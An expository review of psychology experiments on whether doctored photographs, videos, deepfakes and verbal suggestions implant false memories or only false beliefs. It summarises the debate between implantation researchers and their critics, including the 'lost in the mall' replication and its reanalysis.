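A researcher and a participant sit facing each other while a camera films them. The researcher performs a long list of actions, such as looking under the table, and the participant copies each one before the next. After the participant leaves, the researcher performs a few extra actions on camera. An editor combines this footage with shots of the participant watching something else, so that the participant appears to be watching the extra actions. The doctored clip never shows the participant performing them, but because participants copied everything they watched, a participant who believes the clip can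 infer that they copied these actions too.

In *Digitally manipulating memory*, Nash, Wade and Lindsay (2009) used this procedure to separate the effects of false evidence and imagining, which the balloon experiment had combined. Participants saw doctored videos suggesting that they had performed actions they had not. They also imagined performing some of those actions and some others, and took a memory test two weeks later. Either the video or the imagining alone was often enough to distort what participants believed and remembered. When participants had both seen and imagined an action, the effects at least added up, and some results suggested that the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two. So false evidence can distort memory without a guided imagery exercise, at least for small actions, but it is likely to have more effect with one.

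A second experiment, in Nash, Wade and Brewer's *Why do Doctored Images Distort Memory?*, looked at three possible reasons such videos work. A clip could make an action feel familiar, help people picture it, or be so credible that they become less strict about what they accept as a memory.

The researchers divided 60 students and staff into three groups, and everyone copied 26 actions. Two days later, they all watched 12 short clips twice. Ten showed actions they had performed and two showed actions they had not. The first group saw doctored footage of themselves watching the researcher. The second saw the same footage with their own half of the picture masked, and the third saw a stranger performing the actions in another room. The experimenter did not say where the clips came from. Minutes later, participants rated from 1 to 8 how firmly they believed they had performed each action and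 how clearly they remembered doing it.

Even the clips of the stranger raised ratings of both belief and memory, compared with actions that people had neither performed nor seen on video. Those clips could not be evidence of anything the participant had done, so this part of the effect must come from something like familiarity. The clips of the researcher raised ratings no more than those of the stranger, although they showed the right person in the right room, which counts against the idea that visual detail drives the effect. The footage that included the participants had a much larger effect than either. Nash and colleagues concluded that credibility was the main reason, because only this footage seemed to prove that the participant had been there.

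Another possible explanation is that seeing oneself on screen makes it easier to picture oneself clapping or saluting. Nash and colleagues answer that this should have raised ratings for every action, and that they subtracted the ratings for actions not in the video before comparing the groups. This addresses a general boost to the imagination, but not the possibility that seeing oneself together with a particular action makes an especially convincing image. They also accept that imagery might matter more after a long delay or for events in the distant past, such as a childhood balloon ride.

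Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) give the clearest numbers on the size of the effect on memory in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*. They put 20 people, 18 of them women, through the same procedure and gave them separate questionnaires about memory and belief two days after the session. The scales again ran up to 8.

| Type of action | Mean belief rating | Mean memory rating |
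|---|---|---|
| Performed | 7.15 | 7.30 |
| Not performed, but in a doctored clip | 5.93 | 5.78 |
| Neither performed nor in a clip | 2.20 | 2.33 |

For the faked actions, 58% of participants' memory ratings were a 7 or an 8. On these figures, the doctored clips moved people most of the way from "I didn't do this" to the ratings they gave actions they had really performed, nearly as much for memory as for belief. The effect on memory was far stronger than any in the gambling experiments. Part of it persisted after the researchers revealed which clips were fake, which would be odd if people had only been reporting what they had concluded from the video.

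A high memory rating is still weak evidence that someone remembers an action. Participants did not have to describe the moment when they had supposedly saluted, and some may have used the memory scale to express how sure they were that they had done it. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the memory questionnaire first, because pilot tests had shown that this order helped people distinguish memory from belief. Participants had also watched the faked actions twice, only minutes earlier, and might have confused the clip with the original session. That would be a source monitoring error, but a modest one, because they would remember seeing the action and be wrong only about where. The two-week delay in Nash, Wade and Lindsay's study makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to a fresh impression of the video.

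The actions were also easy to get wrong. Everyone has clapped and clicked their fingers many times, so one more such action among 26 would hardly stand out. When Nash, Wade and Brewer told participants that they had never performed two of the actions in the video, 60% picked out both, though many said they were making educated guesses. Most people therefore still had some information that could separate the real actions from the false ones, but had not used it until they were given a reason to.

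Clark and colleagues write that suggestive procedures generally change beliefs more easily than memories. The gambling experiments fit that pattern well. Participants accepted that they had broken the rules, or signed statements that they had seen someone else do so, but few described anything that sounded like a memory. The reports of remembering come mainly from ratings people gave for actions too trivial to be memorable.

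## The case that many of these reports are beliefs or guesses, not memories

Chris Brewin of University College London and Bernice Andrews of Royal Holloway, University of London, think researchers have counted too many false memories. They accept that suggestion changes what people believe about their past, and that some people come to picture events that never happened. But they argue that researchers have used the term "false memory" for beliefs, guesses, stray images and possibly some real memories. If they are right, most implantation studies, including those with doctored photographs, overstate how often people remember the invented event.

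In the 1990s, therapists and psychologists fought over whether people who recovered memories of abuse were remembering real events or ones a therapist had suggested. Expert witnesses still cite the mall study in court cases about adults' memories of childhood. Andrews and Brewin both give expert evidence in such cases, for the prosecution and the defence. In *False Memories and Free Speech* (2016), they warn that exaggerating false memories could lead courts to dismiss people who really were abused. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, they ask how far anyone can trust the experimenters' judgments, and what exactly the participants remembered.

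### Three standards for a false memory

Brewin and Andrews gathered 22 sets of results from implantation studies on adults. The research teams had used different coding schemes, so Brewin and Andrews sorted the results by how strict each scheme was. The loosest standard counts any recollective experience, including vague images and speculation about how the event might have gone. A stricter one excludes images that people didn't take for memories. The strictest, for what they call a full false memory, also requires some evidence that the person was confident in the memory.

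| Standard | Weighted average | Median | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recollective experience | 47% | 34% | 12% to 93% |
| Leaving out images not taken for memories | 25% | 16% | 0% to 65% |
| Full false memory | 15% | 12% to 15% | 3% to 26% |

Most teams' schemes fit only one or two of these rows, so each row draws on a different mix of studies. That partly explains the fall from 47% to 15%, but the fall is also large within single studies. Porter and colleagues suggested events such as serious accidents and animal attacks to 77 students, and counted 56% with at least some recollection and 26% with a complete memory.

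Brewin and Andrews suspect that even 15% is too high, because people had doubts about memories that coders called clear. In one study using the spilled punch bowl, students with clear false memories rated their confidence in them at an average of 2.6 out of 5. In the example published from that study, the student recalled some drinks on a table, did not think there had been a pitcher, and said "maybe I bumped the glasses or something". Brewin and Andrews suggest that the student may have attached a real memory of a smaller accident to the suggested wedding.

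### Coders and participants disagree

Few researchers had asked participants directly whether they remembered the invented event. Otgaar and colleagues did so after telling 89 students a false story about a balloon ride. Coders judged that 36% had a memory of the ride, but only 20% of the students said they remembered it. Another 20% said they believed the ride had happened but did not remember it.

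Other researchers replied that coders can also miss memories, since some people who remember an event describe it too vaguely. Andrews and Brewin re-examined figures published by Otgaar and colleagues and found that the errors did not cancel out. Participants reported no memory in 41% of the cases where observers saw one, but reported a memory in only 9% of the cases where observers saw none.

Guided imagery may explain part of the gap. Coders find more false memories in studies that use it, but Brewin and Andrews found no sign that participants in those studies rated their own belief or memory higher. When an interviewer asks someone to imagine the weather and the people at an event, the transcript will include descriptions of both. The participant may know that these details came from the exercise, but a coder reading the transcript often can't tell.

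Participants can also seem to report a memory when they are reporting a belief. Smeets and colleagues asked people in the Netherlands about nonexistent footage of the assassination of the politician Pim Fortuyn. About two-thirds seemed to say they remembered it. When the researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of those statements turned out to be about beliefs, so roughly one participant in eight reported something like a recollection.

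Researchers who defend implantation studies have also criticized each other's work for counting beliefs as memories. In 2015, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of the students they had told about an invented teenage crime developed rich false memories of it. Drouin and colleagues report that Wade and two colleagues recoded the transcripts, separating people who claimed to remember the crime from those who accepted or imagined it. The rate fell to between 26% and 30%, depending on the coding scheme.

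### The mall study, repeated

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, repeated the mall study with 123 adults in Ireland, five times as many as in the original. They published their plans in advance and later shared their data. They followed the original procedure but held the interviews by video call.

A relative had to be reasonably confident that the participant had never been lost in a shopping centre. Murphy's team excluded 63 other people, about a third of those who started, because their relatives said it might have happened.

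Two coders read each transcript, and a third settled disagreements. A partial memory had to include some remembering, however minor, and speculation alone did not count. By the second interview, the coders had found full false memories in 10 people and partial ones in 33, or 35% altogether. The coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of .60), even after extensive training.

At the end of the second interview, the researchers also asked participants whether they remembered being lost and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, explain that they wanted to give participants the final say because of the dispute over coding. Only 14% said they remembered the event, while another 52% believed it had happened but didn't remember it. The 35% and 14% figures describe the same people, so the gap between them can't come from chance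 differences in who took part.

Coders also judged that participants remembered more of the true events than they claimed to, 87% compared with 75%. That difference is modest compared with the one for the false event, where the coders' figure was two and a half times the participants' own.

Murphy and colleagues then showed extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 members of the public, who acted as mock jurors and were not warned that some of the events were invented.

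| Who judged the 111 accounts | A memory | A belief without a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves | 12% | 54% |
| Trained coders | 32% | not coded |
| Mock jurors | 39% | 41% |

Jurors, who were furthest from the experience, identified the most memories. Even when a participant had reported neither remembering nor believing the event, jurors concluded that it had happened in 58% of their verdicts. That figure calls for some caution because jurors had little reason to doubt an ordinary story about a lost child.

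The interviews may not have caused all of the memories reported by the 14%. Eighteen people had already reported some memory of being lost in their first written answers, and eight of them still claimed one at the end. Those eight could have formed a false memory as soon as they read the story, or they could have been recalling a real episode. Of the 105 who reported no memory at first, nine (about 9%) later said they remembered being lost. Three people claimed at every stage to remember being lost, even after the researchers had explained the deception. Leaving them out lowers the coded rate only from 35% to 33%.

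People who claimed to remember the fake event also held that memory less firmly than their real ones. They rated their willingness to testify in court that the event had happened at 5.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.2 for true events. After learning that one story was fake, 85% of all participants correctly identified it, though they could have done so partly by elimination.

### The reanalysis

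Andrews and Brewin used the shared transcripts to check what the 43 people coded as having false memories had said. In *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, Tombs quotes Andrews as saying that nobody had independently scrutinized the raw data from an implantation study before.

They listed six core details of the invented story: being lost for an extended time, crying, being in a large shop or mall, getting help from an elderly woman, being reunited with the family, and the participant's age at the time. For each one, they recorded whether the participant recalled it explicitly, recalled something different, was uncertain, could not recall it, or did not mention it.

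Drouin and colleagues report that participants explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 of the six details. Those with full false memories averaged 2.70, those with partial ones averaged 1.09, and nobody recalled more than four. Being lost was the central event of the story, but 20% of those with full false memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not explicitly recall it. Of those with partial false memories, 39% recalled none of the six details.

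Andrews and Brewin also looked for signs of real events and found that 31% of all 123 participants had described a related experience that differed from the invented one, such as being lost somewhere else. About half of the people with coded false memories had done so. The percentages work out to 22 of these 43 people, compared with 16 of the other 80 (20%). Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate of false memories might be as low as 4%. That is about five of the 123 people, or the ten full cases minus the half who described a possibly real event.

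Royal Holloway's announcement, *new research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, was less careful than the analysis. It stated that half of those judged to have false memories "had actually been lost before", and that none had reported an entirely false memory. The transcripts can show that someone described being lost on another occasion, but not that it happened. A memory can also be false without reproducing every suggested detail.

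### The replies

In *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, Murphy and Greene (2025) replied for the replication team. Their main objection, as Drouin and colleagues summarise it, is that counting details is a poor way to recognise a memory. People rarely mention their age when describing a childhood event, and none of the participants with full false memories did. The method also gives every detail equal weight, so naming the shopping centre counts as much as being lost. It leaves out anything participants added and how clear the memory seemed to them.

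In one interview that Murphy and colleagues published, a participant who had remembered nothing a week earlier described running downstairs into a clothes shop, realising that their mother wasn't there, and meeting a kind old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt. They denied being upset, had no idea how old they had been, and could not remember being reunited with their mother. This person would get credit for the shopping centre and the old woman, perhaps for being lost, but not for the skirt, which was not in the standard story. Yet the skirt is the most memory-like detail in the account, although the participant mentioned it only after the interviewer asked what the woman looked like.

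Wade, Loftus and colleagues argued in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that a false memory should contain pieces of real experience, general knowledge and speculation, because people reconstruct the past from fragments. Finding such pieces therefore does not prove that the memory is true. This is a strong reply to the 4% estimate, which does not count an account as a false memory if it contains a possibly real episode. But it does not address the partial cases in which participants never recalled being lost, which were hardly memories of the invented event.

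### One coding scheme for eight studies

The best evidence against the lowest estimates is *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016), which predates the reanalysis. It used one scheme to recode 423 transcripts from final interviews. Four of the eight studies used a balloon ride as the invented event. The others used the punch bowl, trouble with a teacher, or one of several events.

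Scoboria's team wanted to avoid relying on the words "I remember", which people may say to please an interviewer. The team considered seven features of each report: statements of remembering, acceptance of the suggestion, elaboration beyond it, imagery, coherence, emotion, and the absence of a rejection. Separate pairs of raters judged different features. The final categories depended mainly on acceptance, elaboration and imagery, with a separate category for people who said at the end that they had no memory.

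| Category | What the raters found | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | At least moderate acceptance, elaboration and imagery | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | At least moderate acceptance, some elaboration and imagery | 8.5% |
| Accepted only | Some acceptance, but too little else for a memory | 23.0% |
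| Rejected | Vivid account, but the person denied remembering | 10.4% |
| No memory | No acceptance of the event | 36.2% |

The top three categories make up about 30% of the sample. Including those who only accepted the event, 53% showed at least some belief in it.

Participants' own statements support the top two categories, full and robust false memories. Of the people in these categories, 91% had clearly said that they remembered the event, compared with 36% of those with partial false memories. They also rated their sense of remembering 1.29 standard deviations higher than people with no memory, a large difference. So coders using a careful scheme can identify many of the people who feel that they remember. But without people's explicit denials, the coders would have been wrong about the 10% who gave vivid accounts and then said they had no memory.

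Scoboria and colleagues object to treating any single rate as a limit. In conditions that combined personal details, an imagination exercise and a story without a photograph of the event, 46% of people had at least a partial false memory, compared with 26% in the other conditions. The conditions came from different studies, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Several of the researchers had also run the original experiments, so this check is less independent than the later reanalysis.

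The strict estimates are closer than the argument suggests. Andrews and Brewin note that their 15% falls between the published figures for robust false memories (11%) and for robust and full ones combined (22%), which they read as confirmation. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, reply that 15% would still be a serious problem, because even a much rarer psychological disorder affects a huge number of people. They also argue that a student who interviews a volunteer a few times applies far less pressure than a therapist who works with a troubled client for weeks.

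Andrews and Brewin dispute that the laboratory procedure is mild. A therapist can say that an event probably happened, but did not witness it. In an implantation study, trusted relatives seem to confirm the event, and participants sometimes see a doctored photograph of it. This kind of deception may be the main reason the experiments work. If so, the results apply best to situations where people encounter convincing fake evidence.

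### What has to be reported

The two sides disagree about what someone must report before it counts as a memory. They are reading similar transcripts, and in the mall dispute the same ones. Murphy's coders counted a report as a memory if it contained any element of remembering. Scoboria's raters required the person to accept that the event happened and add details to it. Brewin and Andrews require the person to experience recollection and be confident that it is accurate. In their reanalysis, they also asked whether the person was recognisably describing the suggested event.

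The claim that people can come to remember whole events that never happened needs a strict standard, which partial cases do not meet. By that standard, roughly 10 to 20 percent of participants in these experiments seem to have formed false memories, since strict coding and participants' own answers both give rates in that range. A looser standard is reasonable for showing that suggestion affects how people think about their past, as long as researchers don't call the result remembering.

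Drouin and colleagues add that the usual evidence for separating full from partial memories is circular. Researchers define partial memories as vaguer and less detailed, then support the distinction by showing that readers find them that way. Drouin and colleagues suggest measuring the strength of a false memory on a scale instead.

### What this means for doctored photographs and video

The criticism applies strongly to the partial false memories in the first balloon experiment, because the people who had them thought the ride probably hadn't happened. It applies less to the four clear cases, although the 67% those people gave was their confidence that the ride had happened, not that they remembered it. Brewin and Andrews note that this was the strongest belief in a false event in any study they reviewed.

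Later balloon experiments show the same gap between belief and memory. In Wade and colleagues' experiment, judges thought that most participants believed they had taken the ride. Once Brewin and Andrews excluded mental images that people didn't take for memories, only 10% to 23% had a false memory, depending on whether they had seen the photograph or the description first. Hessen-Kayfitz and Scoboria showed doctored photographs to 82 students, and excluding such images lowered the rate from 34% to 13%. Those students also rated how much they remembered the ride rather than just knew about it, and no group averaged more than 1.74 out of 7.

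That average could hide a real effect in a few people, even though it looks like strong evidence against one. If 13% of students had chosen 5 and everyone else had chosen 1, the average would be about 1.5. Researchers would need to publish the distribution of individual ratings to show whether a few students gave high ratings.

The objection that participants may be remembering real events is weaker for the balloon ride study than for the mall study, since parents would nearly always know about a balloon ride. It hardly applies to the events in the video experiments, because the researchers had filmed the session and knew what the participant had done.

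For video, it matters more what participants meant by their answers. Most people who accepted the doctored gambling clip reported a belief but did not describe the act, which fits the critics' position well. Clark and colleagues' participants, however, gave high memory ratings to small actions they had never performed. The Fortuyn study is a reason to be careful with such ratings, because people in it also seemed to claim memories until someone asked what they meant.

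### When a false belief is enough

For many practical purposes, it may not matter whether a person remembers an event or only believes it happened. Scoboria and colleagues cite a combined analysis of eight experiments, with 1,369 participants, in which researchers suggested false childhood experiences with food. People who came to believe the experience had happened changed how they said they would behave, and remembering it as well made no further difference. However, the outcomes were mostly about what people would eat, and Brewin and Andrews describe the effects on actual eating in such studies as small.

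In two of the studies in the mega-analysis, 116 people rated their belief in the invented event from 1 to 8. Half gave a rating above the midpoint, and 28% chose the maximum. Belief did not differ reliably between people with robust false memories and people with none. The groups were small, so the analysis could have missed a moderate difference, but the result fits the gambling experiments, where students accepted blame and gave up their fee without remembering anything.

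Andrews and Brewin concede that strengthening someone's false belief that they suffered abuse is as reprehensible as implanting a memory of it, and that such a belief could be enough to start an investigation. But they think a case resting on belief alone would be very unlikely to reach court.

That depends on someone finding out that it is only a belief, and the mock jurors in Ireland were poor at this. Drouin and colleagues advise expert witnesses not to rely on the 1995 mall study alone, and to explain that a "full" or "partial" label does not show whether an event took place. They also want experts to present both Shaw and Porter's 70% and Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis as outliers. This advice is less helpful for the reanalysis, because its 4% comes from the same interviews as the 35%, and an expert who gives either number has to explain what counted as a memory. In *Is It Time To Leave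 The Shopping Mall Behind*, Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) question whether such laboratory definitions can be applied to real disputes.

The difference between believing and remembering still matters when someone asks a witness how they know. The student who said the gambling video was "quite clear" could name the source of the belief, so an investigator would know to examine the video. A witness who has begun to picture the event may sincerely say they remember it, and the investigator would have less reason to check where that mental image came from.

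## The case that pictures mislead no more than words

Someone who fakes a photograph of a childhood balloon ride could make the same false claim about the past in a sentence or two. Some of the psychologists behind the balloon experiments came to suspect that the suggestion is the main cause of the false memories, helped by the interviews and imagining that follow, and that a picture is just one way to deliver it. If so, people who read about an invented event should form as many false memories as people who see a doctored photograph of it.

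The first balloon experiment can't test whether pictures mislead more than words, because it had no group that read about the ride instead of seeing the photograph. Sacchi and colleagues found that doctored photographs led people to misremember the 1989 protest in Tiananmen Square, but, as Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, that study had no such group either.

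Doctored photographs and videos have not reliably produced more false memories than words in studies that compared them. But adding a picture to a spoken or written false claim can still lead to many more false memories, even if the picture is real.

### The balloon ride in 45 words

In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Kimberley Wade, who had both worked on the first balloon experiment, compared a doctored photograph of the ride with a written description of about 45 words. Each of their 44 participants saw one or the other and spent a week trying to remember the ride and three real events. Those who read the description were more likely to report false images or memories and to speculate about the ride.

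Wade and colleagues later listed the rates of false images or memories in 13 implantation studies. The highest rate, 81%, came from this experiment, presumably from the people who read the description. This count is loose because it includes people who reported only images.

Garry and Wade thought a description gives the imagination "free rein", whereas people who see the photograph have to accept the basket and the passengers it shows. They also proposed that people process the description more easily and mistake that ease for familiarity with the event.

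The description may have produced more false memories partly because it named the participant's hometown, which a picture of a balloon could not do, and not only because it was in words. Personal details of this kind seem to matter a great deal. When Scoboria and colleagues recoded eight implantation studies, they found false memories in 40% of people whose suggestion included personal details and 24% of the others.

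Wade and colleagues also failed to repeat the result in their later balloon experiment with 53 people. In the first interview, about half of the participants were given only a description and the rest only a doctored photograph, much as in 2005, but the description had no advantage. Wade and colleagues suggest that the missing hometown might explain this. Another possible reason is that each 2005 booklet mixed photographs with descriptions, so the description of the ride may have seemed especially easy to take in next to the pictures.

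In the second interview, everyone received the other version. By the third, those who had started with the description reported more false images and memories (p = .04). Judges also rated their belief in the ride higher, at an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for those who had started with the photograph. Both groups had received both versions by then, so this is an effect of order and doesn't establish that words alone mislead people more than pictures alone.

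Of the 27 people in the experiment who read the description first, 13 noticed that the photograph did not match what they had pictured. One had imagined a smaller and more enclosed basket, and another did not remember so many people being there. Although the mismatch could have made them suspicious, six of the 13 still ended up with a false memory, and three more reported mental images of the ride. However, the people who had pictured the ride most vividly had the most to compare with the photograph, so the mismatch may have made some of them doubt it without this showing in the figures.

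The eight recoded studies give no sign that doctored photographs produce more false memories than words do either. Scoboria and colleagues found false memories in 26% of people who saw a photograph of the invented event and 34% of people who did not. The confidence interval for that difference runs from zero to 16 percentage points. All the photographs showed a balloon ride, while many of the other participants heard about a spilled punch bowl or trouble with a teacher, so the gap may have more to do with the events than with the pictures. The eight studies also include Garry and Wade's, so this is not a separate confirmation of their result.

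Words can also mislead people without the interviews. Wade and Laney (2008), in *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, describe experiments in which people fill in questionnaires about food and childhood, and later receive a profile that a computer has supposedly generated from their answers. Everyone in the group gets the same profile, which might include the claim that hard-boiled eggs once made them sick. Wade and Laney report that this method, which needs no pictures, creates false memories in about half of the people who receive the profile. Many of these are probably false beliefs rather than memories, since the evidence comes mostly from questionnaires.

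### A genuine photograph and an invented prank

The Slime experiment is the strongest evidence that a picture can add to words. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues read 45 students three stories about their school days, all supposedly from their parents. Two were true. The third, which was made up, said that in first or second grade the student and a friend had slipped Slime, a toy goo, into their teacher's desk and had to sit facing a wall for half an hour. It used the teacher's real name.

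Before each story, 23 of the students, chosen at random, received their class photograph from that year. The other 22 only heard the stories. Both groups did guided imagery and then tried at home for a week to remember the prank, using a printed copy of the story and, in the photo group, a copy of the class picture. Two judges who did not know which students had photographs then classified what each student said.

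| What students reported about the prank | Story only (22 students) | Story and class photograph (23 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, first session | 14% | about 30% |
| Memories, a week later | 23% | 65% |
| Images but no memories, a week later | 23% | 13% |

The 30% rate is implied by the published test statistic. The difference in the first session could easily be due to chance, but the difference after a week is unlikely to be. Its size is still uncertain because there were so few students. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's formula) run from about 10% to 43% without the photograph and from 45% to 81% with it.

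Students who the judges decided had memories of the prank rated those memories about as highly as their memories of the true events. When told that one of the three stories was false, 42 of the 45 students picked the prank, which was an easy guess because the experiment had focused on it. Even so, many were surprised when this was confirmed. One said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!"

Lindsay and colleagues offer three explanations for the photograph's effect. It may have made the story more credible, even though it showed only a class posing for a school picture. It may have helped students speculate about details such as which classmate had been their accomplice, when students without a photograph might not have remembered anyone from first grade. And students may have blended what they saw in the picture, such as the teacher's face, with what they imagined, until the result was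 vivid enough to be mistaken for a memory, which would be a source monitoring error.

The timing fits the second and third explanations better. Most of the gap opened during the week in which students were trying to build up the scene, whereas a photograph that worked mainly by making the story credible should have had much of its effect at once. Students' confidence that the prank had happened was similar in the two groups at first, but a week later it averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the photograph and 2.4 without it. Extra effort does not seem to explain the difference, since both groups said they had worked on the memory about six times.

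This result rules out the broadest form of the view, that pictures contribute nothing. It fits better with the idea that the suggestion misleads people, because both groups received the false claim in words and the photograph was genuine. It may also help explain why doctored balloon photographs have not misled people more than descriptions have. A class photograph gives people faces and a setting but leaves the prank to their imagination, whereas a doctored photograph fixes what the event looked like. This explanation is a guess, because nobody in the experiment saw a doctored picture of the prank. Lindsay and colleagues also caution that the effect might not occur with other invented events.

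### Deepfakes of news stories and films

Deepfakes are videos, and sometimes images or audio, in which AI software has replaced one person's face or voice with another's. In *Deepfake false memories* (2022), Murphy and Flynn tested whether deepfake videos distort memory more than text or photographs do. Across two experiments, 682 people read invented news stories as text, as text with a photograph, or as text with a deepfake video. The videos did not consistently produce more false memories than the other two formats, although some people who saw them reported remembering the events, and participants called them convincing and dangerous.

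Murphy and colleagues got a similar result in 2023 with invented film remakes. In an online survey, 436 people each considered four real remakes and two invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith in the lead. A short text described each film, and half also came with a clip. For the invented films, the clips were deepfakes that hobbyists had posted online. Once participants knew which films were fake, they rated how convincing each deepfake was.

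| Invented remake | "Remembered" from text and a deepfake | "Remembered" from text alone | How convincing the deepfake was (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% | 62 |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% | 50 |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% | 72 |
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% | 70 |

None of the differences between formats was statistically significant. The simple averages across the four films were 49% with a deepfake and 49.5% without. If about half of the answers came from each format, the margin of error on the difference is roughly seven percentage points either way, so the clips could have had a small effect but probably not a large one.

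"Remembered" is a broad term here, because Murphy and colleagues counted people as having a memory if they said they had seen the remake, seen clips of it, or merely heard of it. Someone can have heard of a film without remembering anything about it. People who had just watched a deepfake could also truthfully say they had seen a clip. That should have raised the numbers for deepfakes, which makes the lack of any advantage more striking.

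The tie is hard to interpret because everyone read that the remake existed and then had to say whether they had seen it. If half of them would have said yes to any plausible title, the two formats would tie even if neither had misled anyone. *Captain Marvel* may be an example, since some people were probably thinking of the original film, which had come out only a year before the supposed remake.

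Participants' later judgments are more informative. Murphy and colleagues warned them that some of the films might be invented, then asked them to rate how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. After this warning, a clip raised the average rating for real remakes from 62 to 71 but made no difference for invented ones (29 with a deepfake and 30 without).

Both sets of experiments concern public events. People have no personal experience to check against a report that Will Smith once played a certain part, so they can only judge whether it sounds familiar. A video of someone's birthday party might persuade them more, because it seems to prove that they were there, or less, because they know their own family and house. The film clips were also several years old and only moderately convincing, so they are a poor guide to newer material such as AI-generated video of edited stills.

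### Six comparisons in 22 studies

Ching and colleagues looked for every study published up to April 2024 on how deepfakes affect people's beliefs, memories or behaviour, and found 22. Only six compared deepfakes with the same kind of misinformation presented as text, or as text with a photograph. Of those six, only the news and film studies measured memory. Gillian Murphy of University College Cork worked on both studies and on the review, so another laboratory needs to test the finding that deepfakes distort memory no more than text.

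The other four comparisons asked how credible people found the message, and their results conflict. People rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid than text in two of them, but not in the two by Hameleers and colleagues in the Netherlands. One possible reason is that video quality varied a lot. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review checked whether people found the deepfakes believable, and without such a check a null result might just mean that the video was unconvincing.

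None of the 22 studies tested people again later. Ching and colleagues think the studies could therefore have missed a "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember its content but forget why they doubted it. Someone might distrust a clip today because the mouth moves oddly, and a month later remember the scene but forget the odd movement. This could plausibly favour video, which gives people a ready-made scene to remember, but there is no direct evidence that it does. In the balloon experiments, which lasted a week, photographs gained no such advantage over descriptions.

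### Where pictures did more than words

The doctored gambling videos are the main evidence that pictures mislead more than words. Students who saw one were more likely to accept an implausible accusation, or to testify against a partner, than students who were only told that a video existed. Those students received the same accusation in words, so seeing the video clearly had an added effect. But the video may have persuaded students because it was evidence, and a printed log of the same bets, which the researchers did not test, might have been just as convincing. Seeing a video also mainly affected what people accepted rather than what they remembered.

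Photographs can also make people more likely to say they remember an event, even when the photographs don't prove it happened. In *Photographs cause false memories for the news*, Strange, Garry and colleagues (2011) showed 98 students 40 headlines for four seconds each. Students then had eight seconds to say whether they remembered learning about the event, only knew it had happened, or neither. Two of the headlines were invented, including one about Tony Blair being in trouble over a failed rescue in Baghdad. When that headline came with photographs, they showed Blair looking dejected and speaking in Parliament.

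Students claimed to remember more of the invented events when there were photographs (a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). For true headlines, the rate also rose, from 27% to 45%. The photographs did not reliably change how often students said they merely knew about an event, which suggests that the effect was specific to the feeling of remembering. The numbers are small, though. Each student saw only two invented headlines, and only five students claimed to remember one without a photograph.

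The experiment involved no interviews, guided imagery or pressure, but students had reason to assume that all the headlines were real. *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims* (Cardwell, Henkel and colleagues, 2016) gave participants no such reason to assume the claims were true. In the first of its five experiments, 89 students pretended to give food to some of 40 unfamiliar animals, such as the shoebill, and to take food from others, by moving beans between a bag and a bowl. Soon afterward they saw each name again and said whether they had given that animal food. Half of the names now came with a photograph of the animal, which was never eating.

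Students were more likely to say that they had fed an animal if they saw its photograph. Cardwell and colleagues think this is because a picture of a shoebill, for example, makes it easier to bring related thoughts and images to mind. People then mistake that ease for a sign that they have dealt with one before. In support of this, the photographs had more effect when the animals were unfamiliar, and they also made people more willing to believe claims about what somebody else had done. However, people were judging which of 40 odd-sounding animals had received a bean. Most would have been close to guessing, so a slight feeling of familiarity could change their answer without creating anything like a memory.

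Researchers have used ease of processing to explain opposite results. Garry and Wade used it to explain why a description misled people more than a photograph, and Cardwell and colleagues used it to explain why a photograph misled people more than a bare name. Both could be right, since a name like "shoebill" brings little to mind and a story about a balloon ride brings a lot. But researchers can't use ease to predict whether words or pictures will mislead people more in a new case unless they measure it separately. Cardwell's team did measure it, by having another group of people rate how easily they could think of things related to each animal with and without its photograph.

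### An experiment that could settle it

The existing experiments do not answer the question because each leaves out part of the comparison.

| Experiment | Formats compared | Participants' own past | When people were tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry and Wade | Description, or doctored photograph | Yes | Over a week |
| Lindsay and colleagues | Story, or story with genuine photograph | Yes | Over a week |
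| *Deepfake false memories* | Text, text with photograph, or text with deepfake | No | Immediately |
| Murphy and colleagues | Text, or text with deepfake | No | Immediately |
| Nash and Wade | Accusation, or accusation with doctored video | Yes | Soon afterward |

A better experiment would present the same false claim about each participant's past, randomly assigning people to receive it as text, an edited photograph or a video. All three versions would have to include the same details, so if the photograph shows the participant's sister, the text should mention her. A fourth group would answer the same questions without receiving the claim, to show how many people say yes anyway.

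Researchers would then ask about belief and memory separately, on the same day and again some weeks later, and have people describe whatever they say they remember. They would also need to leave out guided imagery, or give it to only half of each group, because it could otherwise hide any difference between the formats.

Such an experiment would need many more participants than the balloon studies, such as Garry and Wade's, which had 44. If 15% of people formed a false memory from text and 25% from video, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold (p < .05).

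The pattern of results would also help show why pictures matter, if they do. If people treat an image mainly as proof, the photograph and the video should raise belief at once, and telling people the image is fake should remove most of the effect. If an image mainly gives people material to imagine with, it should affect memory more than belief, and the gap should widen over the following weeks, as it did for the students who took their class photographs home.

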